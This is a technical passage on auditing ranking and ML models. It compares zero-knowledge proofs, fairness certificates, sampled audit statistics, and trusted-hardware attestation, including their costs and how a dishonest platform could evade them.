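*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a general system for such certificates. The system uses EZKL, a toolkit that turns a model saved in a common file format into a circuit. The provider proves the model's output on each test example separately, and every proof includes a hash of the weights. Anyone can check that the hashes match and calculate the score. Customers of the live service can later challenge the provider to prove that a model with the same hash produces the answer they received.

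The provider can publish all the proofs with their outputs. Outsiders can then look for problems the provider did not report, such as higher face recognition error rates for some groups. However, competitors can use the outputs to train a copy of the model. Alternatively, the provider can use another circuit to check all the proofs and reveal only the final score. This protects the model better but hides any unequal error rates.

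The table gives South and colleagues' measurements for one input. The last column multiplies the proving time by 10,000 to show how long one machine would take on a test set of 10,000 inputs.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Size of the prover's key file | Time for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB | 50 minutes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB | 8.6 hours |
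| LSTM, an older type of text model | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB | 4 days |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB | 16 days |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB | 322 days |

nanoGPT has fewer parameters than the image generator but does about four times as much arithmetic. South and colleagues found the key file to be the main limit on model size, because the prover has to hold it in memory.

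Newer provers have surpassed these results. Wang describes EZKL as restricted to small models. *zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of under a minute for language models with more than 4,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT. Its auditor can also choose other metrics, such as the difference in loss between texts about two groups, or the improvement over an earlier committed model. This last metric would suit a platform that promises lower predicted regret with each new version.

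### Fairness certificates

An average score can hide how the model treats a particular person. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each user a certificate for their own case. The certificate is a distance. If a person's non-sensitive data lie within that distance of the user's, the model makes the same decision regardless of that person's gender or other sensitive attributes.

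For example, a toy model might approve a loan when a + 0.5g is at least 2, where a measures the applicant's finances and g is 0 or 1 depending on their group. An applicant with a = 3 is approved in either group, and would be until a fell below 2 in group 0 or below 1.5 in group 1. Those thresholds are 1 and 1.5 away from 3, and the certificate is the smaller distance, 1. An applicant with a = 1.8 is approved in group 1 but rejected in group 0, so no distance, however small, satisfies the definition.

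A neural network's boundary between yes and no consists of many flat pieces. The prover starts in the region around the user's data and searches outwards until it meets the boundary. It then proves a lower bound on the distance, because the exact value would take much more computation. Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of at most eight units each. For a German credit dataset, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 kilobytes.

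The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, so the method is unlikely to work for a large ranking model. It also applies only to classifiers. On a social platform, it would better suit a small filter that decides whether to restrict a post.

Customers would have to wait for such a certificate with every answer. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, avoid most of the delay by checking the company continuously through its customers and leaving the proofs for a later audit:

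1. The company commits to its model and proves that it gives two groups similar rates of favourable decisions on a calibration dataset.
2. Each customer sends a query and receives a signed answer. The customer's software then sends the auditor a hash of the query, the answer and some shared random bits.
3. At the audit, the company commits to every query it answered and proves that the gap between the groups' rates is below a threshold. The auditor picks random queries from each group. For these, the company proves that the committed model gave the answer and that the record matches the customer's hash.

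If the company has misstated the gap by ε, the audit catches it with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

where ν is the number of queries checked in each group. With 3,800 per group, a company that misstates the gap by one percentage point has about a five in a billion chance of escaping.

Answering a query took about a quarter of a second in tests. The audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop for logistic regression, but larger models need far more computation. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *FairZK* that OATH would need about four days for an image classifier with 62,000 parameters.

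OATH assumes that the company, its customers and the auditor do not collude, and that the company cannot invent customers. These assumptions are harder to justify for a feed, because the app that would send the hashes usually belongs to the platform. An independent browser extension could send them instead, but it could confirm only the posts on the screen, since the user never sees the full list of candidates or the features the platform feeds into the model.

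FairZK assesses fairness from a model's weights and each group's average features, without testing individual cases. Consider a model that multiplies one feature by 2, another by −1, and adds the results. If two groups' averages differ by 0.10 on the first feature and 0.05 on the second, their average scores differ by 2 × 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. For a deep network, the proof uses one limit on how much each layer can magnify such differences and another on how far anyone's features lie from their group's average.

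In FairZK, Zhang and colleagues proved such a bound for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. This is a larger scale than FairProof or OATH reached, but FairZK does not replace either, because it gives no certificate for an individual user and does not check which model answered a query. Its experiments covered yes-or-no classifiers, not ranking models. For loans, an auditor could take the averages from a census, but no census covers what people read and like, so a platform would have to calculate the averages from its own private data and prove the calculation.

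### Tying the certificate to the distribution

Luck and colleagues found that a model can pass an audit with over 99% accuracy on a known audit set and fall below 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. South and colleagues had already warned that a provider could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark and then serve that same model. Every proof would be valid because it covers only the test set S, but the auditor wants to know how the model behaves for people outside that set.

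Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published systems at least partly vulnerable. FairProof was not one of the six, because it uses no test set, and neither was OATH, because it checks real customers' queries. However, a company that chooses its own calibration data could still mislead the auditor in OATH's first step.

Their remedy begins with a new definition of a secure certificate. It refers to the model's true error rate over the whole distribution, meaning the population of cases from which the test cases come. For a threshold t and a margin ε, a secure audit has to meet two conditions, each with only a small chance of error:

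- A model with a true rate of at most t passes.
- A model with a true rate above t + 2ε fails.

Models between the two limits may pass or fail, since no finite sample can reliably distinguish rates that are almost equal. The audit must also keep the model secret and prevent the platform from changing it.

A protocol with three steps meets this definition:

1. The platform commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a random test set from the distribution and sends it to the platform.
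3. The platform proves that the committed model's error rate on this test set is at most t + ε.

The platform fixes the model before the auditor draws the test data, so it cannot tailor the model to that data. As in an opinion poll, a random sample then gives a reliable estimate for the whole population. Luck and colleagues prove that the protocol is secure with any standard commitment and zero-knowledge proof, so the chance that a bad model passes is roughly the chance of drawing a misleading sample.

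Kang and three co-authors had proposed the same order in 2022, with a deposit that the provider loses if it cannot prove the accuracy it promised. *zkLLMPoT* also uses this order, but its result applies to a wider population only if the auditor draws the text at random from that population.

### How many fresh sessions an audit needs

Hoeffding's inequality, which set the sample sizes for ZkAudit's censorship audit, also applies here. For a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence, it gives:

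n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) = 3.689 / 0.0008 ≈ 4,611.1

The auditor therefore needs 4,612 fresh sessions. Halving the margin quadruples the number, while greater confidence adds comparatively little:

| Margin | Sessions at 95% confidence | Sessions at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 1,521 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 9,502 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 38,005 |

Suppose a platform declares that at most 10% of sessions have a post with high predicted regret in the top ten. Under the protocol, its model passes if the measured rate is at most 12%, or 553 of the 4,612 sessions. A model with a true rate of 10% passes at least 97.5% of the time, and a model above 14% passes at most 2.5% of the time. The certificate therefore guarantees only that the true rate is at most 14%. To guarantee 10%, an auditor could lower the pass mark to 8%, but the platform would then need a true rate of about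 6% to be confident of passing.

The sample size does not depend on how many users the platform has. It is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true rate is. If the auditor knew the rate was near 10%, the usual normal approximation would give about 865 sessions. The inequality also applies to averages of values between 0 and 1, such as average predicted regret.

Certifying a model's behaviour on test data requires independent sessions. A hundred sessions from each of 46 people would mostly show how the model treats those 46 people, so the auditor should take one session per user.

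Comparing two groups takes many more sessions. To estimate the gap between their rates to within two percentage points, the auditor can measure each rate to within one point, which takes 21,911 sessions per group at 95% confidence. For the same margin and confidence, OATH checks only 299 queries per group, because the company calculates the gap over every query it answered and the sample only tests whether the records are accurate. The result covers only those past queries.

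Retries weaken the guarantee. If a platform submits 40 bad models, each tested on a fresh sample of 4,612 sessions, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. To keep that chance to 2.5%, the auditor would need 9,223 sessions for each attempt. The auditor therefore has to know how many times the platform has tried.

Each new model also needs new test data, because the platform has already seen the old set. A weekly audit would use about 240,000 sessions a year. A model that changes every minute, like ByteDance's, would be out of date before the auditor finished collecting the sample.

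### Who could supply the sessions

The platform has realistic sessions, and those that take place after it commits to a model are fresh. It could commit to a model on Monday and to a list of all Tuesday's sessions on Wednesday. The auditor would then pick 4,612 of them at random. The platform would keep those sessions in the private part of the proof, so the auditor would never see anyone's history. This exposes the least personal data, but the platform could invent sessions or leave out unfavourable ones. Hashes sent by users' own software, as in OATH, would make both harder.

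Volunteers could instead donate sessions through a browser extension. They can consent to sharing their own data, but their feeds may also contain private posts by friends who have not consented. Volunteers may differ from other users, too. If 10% of volunteers' sessions fail the standard but 16% of everyone else's do, a larger panel of volunteers will make the estimate more precise but still too low. A regulator could reduce this bias by inviting users at random, as long as most of them accepted.

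Testing on artificial sessions uses no real person's history. In *P2NIA* (2025), Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company generate this test data from its own training data. Luck and colleagues object that the company would then know and influence the test. An auditor could create artificial users independently, but the certificate would apply to real people only to the extent that the artificial users resembled them.

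The auditor could also keep the test sessions hidden from the platform throughout the audit and reuse them for the next model. Luck and colleagues suggest multi-party computation for this, but it would add a great deal of communication. A protected processor could instead run the test without showing the sessions to the platform or the model to the auditor, if both trusted the hardware.

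## Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected region of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. A platform could use one to test its model on an auditor's hidden sessions. It could also use one to rank everyday feeds and attach a signature to each, so that users could check which program and model produced it. The platform doesn't have to turn the model into a circuit, and the program can run at close to its normal speed. But users have to trust the company that made the chip, and the chip has to withstand attacks by the platform that owns it.

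### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read the memory and replace the program. In a TEE, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, the processor encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. Outsiders also need to know which program is running, so the chip signs a report about its software. This is attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

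1. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the TEE starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. These hashes are the measurement.
3. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. The private one never leaves its memory.
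4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the temporary public key and a random number that the verifier has just sent.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report. The temporary key ties later messages to the same TEE, so the operator cannot present a report from one machine and answer from another. The verifier also needs a policy on what to accept, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out. The verifier might reject firmware older than a certain version.

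A measurement can be correct even if the measured software has a back door. If the system allows remote logins, an administrator can log in and change the program after the chip has signed the report. Software for TEEs therefore leaves out remote access, along with support for a keyboard and screen.

### What a signed feed would show

In the two-post example, the model predicts more replies to post B, which scores 0.1966 against 0.1166 for post A. Suppose X ran its ranking program in a TEE. The program would load the model, formula and settings, hash them into the root of the committed version, rank the posts and sign a record like this:

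```
request     random number from the user's app
program     measurement of the ranking program
version     root of the model, formula and settings
inputs      hash of the user's data and the candidates
feed        B, then A
signature   made with the TEE's temporary key
```

The user's app would check the signature and the chip's report, look up the version in the transparency log, and compare the record with the posts on the screen. If X's servers used a reply weight of 0.5 instead of the declared 5, the program would load a different formula file and compute a different root, so X could not obtain a signed record that listed the declared version and ranked A first.

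*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for funding agencies. A language model scores each application against a rubric, which must stay secret because applicants would otherwise write for the model. The signed record links hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input and the output to the approved model and rubric. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the agency used the declared rubric and did not edit the scores afterwards. The design has no measurements yet. Feeds face a similar problem because creators would also exploit a published formula.

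The attestation record covers everything the measured program does, including the adjustments after the weighted sum and the floating-point arithmetic and variable-length loops that are awkward to express in a zero-knowledge circuit. It describes the computation that served the user, whereas many zero-knowledge systems prove a copy that uses rounded numbers.

Attestation does not cover anything the program reads without hashing. In the May version of X's code, staff could change the formula's weights while the system was running. If the program in the TEE fetched the adjustable reply weight after computing the root, X could lower it to 0.5 and still get a valid signature. Meta patched related weaknesses in WhatsApp's Private Inference, which summarizes users' messages inside TEEs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports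 that an audit before launch found several vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy of messages, and warns that every unmeasured input can become one.

Attestation also doesn't detect false inputs. If the user and A's author follow each other, A's score rises to 0.2666 and A should rank first. X could tell the program that they don't, and the program would correctly rank B first for that input and sign the result. The user knows whom they follow, so they could catch this lie if X opened that part of the input hash to them. They could not check the rest of the candidate list this way.

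### One audit, many users

The signature identifies a program by its hash, so someone has to find out what that program does. For public code, Trask and colleagues suggest that users can leave this work to others. Anyone can rebuild the program from its source and publish the resulting hash, and one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

If the code is private, an auditor would have to read the source at the company, build the program, and publish a signed statement that the program with a given hash ranks by the committed formula and reads no other settings. Every user's app could then accept that hash without the user seeing the code. The auditor would have to return only when the program changes. New formula weights would not require another visit, nor would a model that the platform updates every minute, because the program includes hashes of both in each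 record.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that links an audit to later use of a model in this way:

1. The company loads its encrypted model into a TEE, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and data.
2. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that binds the result to the hashes of the model and the test. A public log stores it.
3. When a user sends a question, a second TEE checks that the model it has loaded matches the hash in the log. It returns the answer with a signature over the model, question, answer and audit result.

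The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of unprotected processor cores and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the unprotected cores. Most of the gap came from the lack of a GPU, and newer hardware has largely removed it.

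Trask and colleagues describe software that lets a company hide part of its code from an auditor, provided the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list, such as addition and matrix multiplication. None of these functions can send data out of the TEE, so the auditor knows that the hidden code cannot leak the test questions. This would do little for a ranking audit, because hidden code could still double the scores of paying subscribers using only multiplication, which is on the list.

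### Graphics chips and fleets of machines

Large models run on GPUs, which had no protection of this kind until a few years ago. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the TEE from the main processor to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, and how the GPU releases the keys for the connection between them only after the reports pass the check. The hardware encrypts data on that connection and on the links between GPUs.

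A ranking service typically uses one group of machines to retrieve candidates, another to store the embedding tables, and a third to run the large model. If only the third runs in TEEs, the platform can still drop a post during retrieval, and the signed record will show a correct ranking of the remaining posts. To rule this out, each machine would have to attest itself to the next and sign what it passes on, and the last machine would include those signatures in the feed's record. Bicakci lists this chaining of evidence across stages as future work.

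Current hardware also makes it harder to connect the machines. In confidential mode, a GPU cannot exchange data directly with the network, so the data have to travel through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a service. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that, within one large server, the signed reports do not cover the software that manages the switch between the GPUs, or the routes it sets up.

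### Overhead on current GPUs

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic on the GPU. On NVIDIA's B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay comes from traffic between the main processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the processor sends to a B200 takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 3.45. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 instructions, confidential mode raised the total time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When they bundled all the instructions into one package, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

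This explains why measurements differ so widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two language models on an older GPU at fixed request rates. Throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second for the smaller model and from 994 to 820 for the larger. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer, respectively, for the first token.

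| GPU and source | Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Wang and colleagues | Two language models | 15–17% less throughput |
| B300, Yin and Wang | Language models, before software fixes | 13–27% less |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | One GPU, standard software | 35–39% less |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% less |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 GPUs, tuned, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5–3.6% less |
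| B200, Asad and Grunseid | 8 GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% less |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | Training on 8 GPUs | Steps take 11–13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

These tests all used language models. A feed ranker reads a lot of data and returns only a few numbers per post, so the row for short answers is probably the closest guide. The overhead would also depend heavily on how the platform moves the data. X's model scores posts independently, but sending 500 candidates to the GPU one at a time would be a mistake, because every transfer has a fixed delay. Asad and Grunseid put the encryption setup alone at 3 to 6 microseconds, and Yin and Wang put the setup of a whole transfer at about 330 microseconds. At the higher figure, 500 separate transfers would add 165 milliseconds, while a single batch would add about 0.33 milliseconds.

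Embedding tables could be a bigger problem. If they don't fit in the GPU's memory, the server has to fetch rows over the encrypted connection. Yin and Wang measured that connection at a fifth of its normal speed.

Even the worst overhead in the table is tiny beside that of a zero-knowledge proof. Testing a Twitter-style model on 10,000 sessions takes about 480 trillion operations, which one server would need about 57 years to prove. A B300 in confidential mode can do about 1,570 trillion operations a second, so it would finish the test in about five minutes even at a thousandth of that speed. Training on attested hardware also looks practical, since it slows training by only 11 to 24%, while Kaizen needs 15 minutes to prove one small training step.

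### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known large service built on attestation is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers requests too demanding for the AI models on a phone. Apple described the design in *Private Cloud Compute* (2024). Apple records the measurement of every software release in a public append-only log and publishes the software within 90 days. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the available servers' attestations and encrypts the request only to those whose measurements appear in the log. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers inspect each release, check that the log is consistent and run the server software on a Mac.

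In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip together. NVIDIA says its Blackwell GPUs support some of the new features. Apple has not published the overhead for either version, but the service shows that attestation can work for a mass-market product.

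If X copied Apple's design for its feed, X's app would be checking X's servers, and a dishonest app could show a green tick regardless of what the record contained. Apple also writes both the server software and the phone software that checks it, but this matters less for Apple because it built the service to keep requests private. A browser extension or an app from another developer could check the signatures instead, as long as X passed the records on.

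Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's summaries process language and don't rank feeds. But WhatsApp's system shows that the owner of a social platform can run TEEs in a consumer product.

### A test that neither side could read

The clearest trial of attestation for an audit took place at Google. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that outsiders had tested a Gemini model they could not see, using questions that Google could not see. According to the technical report by Trask and colleagues, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of a safety benchmark. Their subjects included weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute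 ran a separate test with its own prompts.

Each side uploaded its code and data to the TEE, which ran the test only after both had approved it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial used only public material, the old model GPT-2 and a few questions from an open dataset, so neither side risked revealing a secret.

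The same arrangement would suit auditing a ranking model on hidden, reusable sessions. But Trask and colleagues report that the pilot fell short of its own design in three ways. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code, because rewriting Google's proprietary parts with open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about this gap and accepted it. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, although Google also owned the model and the machine.

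The report's overhead figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. Trask and colleagues say computing time is no longer the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, and a platform that releases a new ranking program every week would need both far more often than Google did.

### When the platform owns the machines

Cloud customers usually choose TEEs to keep secrets from the company that hosts their program. Trask and colleagues argue that this protection fails only if the host and the chip maker collude. For a feed, the host is the platform, which wrote the program, owns the chips and has a reason to want false signatures. It also has years to tamper with its own hardware in private.

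Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated attestation on current chips without help from the manufacturers. When researchers published such attacks in 2025, Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these protections to resist physical attacks. That answer is reasonable for a customer who rents machines in a guarded data centre, but it gives little assurance to someone checking the data centre's owner, who has physical access to the machines.

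A compromised chip also does more damage here than in a privacy service. The blogger deeglaze, in *Move fast, make shit*, notes that a cloud company that had extracted one machine's secrets could send a chosen customer's work to that machine. Apple defends against this by hiding users' identities from the system that assigns requests, so that an attacker with a few compromised servers cannot choose whose data reaches them. This would not stop a dishonest platform, which doesn't need to target particular users. With one chip's signing key, it could run any program on ordinary servers and sign every feed as if the approved program had produced it. An auditor might notice from the records that one chip had signed more feeds in an hour than its hardware could rank, but the platform could avoid detection by extracting keys from several chips.

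Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reaches a similar conclusion about controls on running AI systems in general. Fifteen of twenty mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari finds that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a highly capable state-level operator.

The most direct remedy is for an independent host to own the servers. The platform would supply encrypted software and data without ever touching the hardware. Apple divides control in this way when it uses Google's data centres, with Apple controlling the software and Google the machines. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware involved. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation based on chips from at least two independent vendors. In its own data centres, Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution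 before sealing the server, and an outside observer watches the later checks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes three hosting arrangements for audits of AI models, each distributing trust differently between the parties.

A platform would find it harder to let an outside host run its live feed than to let one run an audit. The host would have to run the ranking service at full scale, close enough to the platform's other servers to avoid delays, and would depend on the platform for its fees. Oracle's role at TikTok shows that a large platform can work with an outside host. A smaller arrangement would place only a few machines with the host and have them rerank a random share of the feeds. Comparing their results with what users saw would reveal a mismatch, provided the platform could not tell in advance which feeds would be checked.

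Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same computation on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each person can rely on the one they trust. A platform would then have to break every type of chip to deceive everyone. But the model has to be on all of them, so breaking any one type is enough to leak it. Different chips may also round numbers differently, so two untampered machines could rank posts with nearly equal scores in different orders.

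How much these weaknesses matter depends on who might cheat. One employee can change the reply weight on an unprotected server in a few minutes and leave no trace visible to outsiders. A company that wanted to forge attestations would have to attack its own hardware, build a second ranking system and keep everyone involved quiet. Attestation therefore protects well against careless errors and quiet adjustments, even on the platform's own machines, but much less well against a company determined to deceive its auditors.

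## Cost at platform scale and cheaper sampled checks

A zero-knowledge proof stays sound even if the platform tampers with every machine it owns, but it is slow to generate. *zkComposer* reports that zkGPT, a prover from 2025, took 147.7 seconds on a 192-core server to generate a proof for a 64-token input to GPT-2. The same server generated the response in 94.55 milliseconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long.

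The ratio has since fallen below 100 for some much larger models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), takes 70 to 95 times as long as running the model. Whether this is practical for a platform's feed depends on the size of its ranking model and the number of feeds it has to prove.

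### Measured proving times

Nearly all recent measurements are for language models. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is the commonly tested model closest in size to the Twitter-style ranker, which has 48.1 million. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran the DeepProve prover on three sizes of GPT-2, which took 104, 222 and 526 seconds for 16 tokens. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds.

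| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 64 | 192-core server | 147.7 s | 109 KB | *zkComposer* |
| zkComposer | GPT-2 | 64 | 192-core server | 30.6 s | 269 KB | *zkComposer* |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 16 | 32 processor threads | 104 s | – | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 | Processor server | 0.30 s per token | – | Xia and colleagues |
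| NanoZK | One block of width 128 | – | One processor | 94.2 s | 5.7 KB | Wang |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 803 s | Under 200 KB | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active | 24 × 1,024 | H100 GPU | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | One reply | RTX 6000D GPU | 450.2 s | 8 MB | Song |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 141 MB | Solberg |
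| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | – | H100 GPU | 0.019 s per token | 4.6–8.3 MB | Xia and colleagues |

These times aren't directly comparable because the proofs establish different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token for each prompt, while a Sable proof covers every token of the reply and the rule that ended it. FlashProve and zkLLM hide the model's weights, but Sable does not. The NanoZK row covers a single small block. Wang projects that a GPU proving all twelve layers of GPT-2 one after another would take about 14 minutes.

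Reported proving times for the same system and model can differ widely. zkGPT's developers reported 21.8 seconds for GPT-2, about a seventh of the time in the table. Xia and colleagues infer that the developers' input had 32 tokens, half as many as in the table's test, but length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because in the DeepProve tests an input eight times as long took 1.8 times as long to prove. zkLLM reportedly took 388.3 seconds on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with a 183 KB proof. Xia and colleagues measured 33.6 seconds at 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds at 2,048, or 249 to 341 times as long as running the model.

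Published times also leave out the time spent committing to the model beforehand, which was 986 seconds for zkLLM and 2,324 seconds for FlashProve. A company that keeps a model for months can ignore this delay, but a platform that updates its ranker every few minutes could not, unless it could commit much faster or recompute only the parts of the commitment that had changed.

Batching also reduces the proving time per input. Sable proved four 4,096-token inputs together in 2.7 times the time it needed for one. The overhead relative to plain inference depends on the inference engine. Sable's proof took 50 times as long as inference on Solberg's own engine and about 90 times as long as inference on a faster standard one. Solberg tries to correct for size by dividing each proving time by both the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. This gives 30.2 trillionths of a second for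 zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on its 32-billion-parameter model.

### The cost of proving every feed

Suppose a platform serves one billion feeds a day and ranks 500 candidates for each, the number Meta gives for its own feed. Suppose also that a machine costs $2.50 an hour, the public price that Solberg uses for one GPU. The best measurement for a ranking model is still the 358.7 seconds that Chen and colleagues needed for one post in their 2024 paper. The cost is then:

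```
time per feed       500 × 358.7 s = 179,350 s, or 49.8 hours
cost per feed       49.8 × $2.50 = about $125
every feed          1,000,000,000 × $125 = $125 billion a day
one in a million    1,000 × $125 = $125,000 a day
```

Proving every feed this way would require about 2.1 billion servers. Proving one feed in a million would require about 2,100 servers and cost $45 million a year, which a large platform could afford.

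The newer provers would greatly reduce these figures, though nobody has published a test of them on a feed. As a rough estimate, if each post is one token and the ranker reads 500 posts from the user's history along with the 500 candidates, proving one feed would take 300 seconds for a ranker the size of GPT-2 at zkAgent's speed. For a ranker with a billion parameters, it would take 0.56 seconds at FlashProve's rate per parameter.

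| Basis of the estimate | Cost per feed | Every feed, per day | One feed in a million, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter-style model, 2024 measurement | $125 | $125 billion | $125,000 |
| Ranker the size of GPT-2, zkAgent's speed | $0.21 | $208 million | $208 |
| Ranker with a billion parameters, FlashProve's rate | $0.0004 | $390,000 | $0.39 |

The estimate in the last row is probably too low. FlashProve reached its rate by proving 24 long inputs together on a far larger model, and small models use a GPU less efficiently. Solberg measured rates six to eleven times as high on a model with 3.3 billion active parameters, partly because the proof had to cover another 27 billion weights that were inactive for any given token. A large embedding table could raise a ranker's rate in the same way. All three estimates also leave out retrieval, filtering and the final sort.

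Trusted hardware costs much less than proofs if the platform wants evidence for every feed. If FlashProve's ratio of 70 to 95 also held for the billion-parameter ranker, ranking a billion feeds without proofs would cost $4,100 to $5,600 a day. Protected GPUs lost 14% of their throughput in the test with short answers, which would add $700 to $900 a day. If the platform spent that added amount on proofs instead, it could prove about one feed in 500 without requiring anyone to trust the chips.

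### Checking a random few

A platform can make a small number of proofs count for all its feeds if it doesn't know in advance which ones it will have to prove. A sampled check could work like this:

1. For every feed it serves, the platform records the version of the system, a hash of the inputs and the order of the posts.
2. At the end of each hour, it puts the records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root in the transparency log. At a billion feeds a day, each tree holds about 42 million records, and 26 hashes are enough to show that a record is in it.
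3. A public random beacon then publishes a number that determines which records to check.
4. The platform proves that the committed system produced those feeds. If it gives no proof, the auditor counts the check as failed.

The platform could leave a feed out of the tree, so users' apps should also ask for the 26 hashes for some of the feeds they receive.

Suppose a share f of all feeds deviates from the declared formula. One random check misses the deviation with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one deviating feed is therefore

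1 − (1 − f)^k

To have a 95% chance of catching a deviation that affects a fraction f of feeds, an auditor must check k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) randomly chosen feeds, which is close to 3/f when f is small. For a deviation in 1% of feeds, k is about 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 checks.

| Share of feeds that deviate | Checks for 95% confidence | Cost at $125 per feed | Cost at $0.0004 per feed |
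|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $3,600 | $0.01 |
| 1% | 299 | $37,000 | $0.12 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $373,000 | $1.16 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $3.7 million | $12 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | $373 million | $1,200 |

The number of checks needed does not depend on how many feeds the platform serves. With 1,000 checks a day, or one in a million feeds under the assumptions above, an auditor has a 95% chance of catching a deviation that affects 0.3% of feeds on the first day. If a deviation lasts 30 days, the auditor could expect to catch it even if it affects only 0.01% of feeds.

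Here f is the share of feeds whose order is wrong, which can be much smaller than the share that the wrong system produced. In the two-post example, post B ranks first whether a reply is worth 2 points or the declared 5, so a scoring proof would still be valid if X's servers used 2. The platform could make such cases detectable by also committing to each post's score, because those scores would not match the declared formula.

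As with a training seed, the random number has to come from outside the platform. If it came from the platform's own root, a dishonest platform could keep making new roots until one selected no deviating feeds. With 299 checks and 1% of feeds deviating, this would take about twenty attempts on average.

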